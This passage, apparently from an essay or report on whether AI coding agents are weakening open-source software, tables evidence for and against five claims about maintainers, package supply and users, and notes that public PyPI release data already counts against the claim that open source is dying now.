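Most of these figures compare one year with the next, and much besides AI changed between 2025 and 2026. A stronger test would compare similar packages whose users adopted agents at different speeds, much as Batikas did with Copilot. The table lists what such comparisons would need to find.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of small projects lose motivation | They quit sooner where agents have replaced direct users | They last as long, or longer because agents do the chores |
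| Developers share fewer packages | Fewer new packages have independent users and still get fixes a year later | That number keeps up with its earlier trend |
| Users end up worse off | Getting working software takes more time or money because good packages are missing | It gets quicker and cheaper even where there are fewer packages |
| Open source collapses as AI use becomes universal | Where nearly everyone uses agents, the supply of packages keeps falling towards zero | Supply levels off, or agent users bring maintainers a substantial reward |
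| Open source is dying now | A growing share of widely used packages go without releases and security fixes | Maintainers look after these packages as well as they did before agents |

The last row is the easiest to check, because release dates and many security fixes are public. The PyPI evidence already counts against the claim that open source is dying now, although it covers only packages that were still popular in December 2025. The best evidence for that claim is the falling rate of resolved issues at large projects, but a project that takes longer to answer its users is still working.

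Harm to users would be the hardest to detect, because users don't notice when a discouraged developer never writes a library. Better agents could also hide the loss for years by making the remaining packages easier to use.
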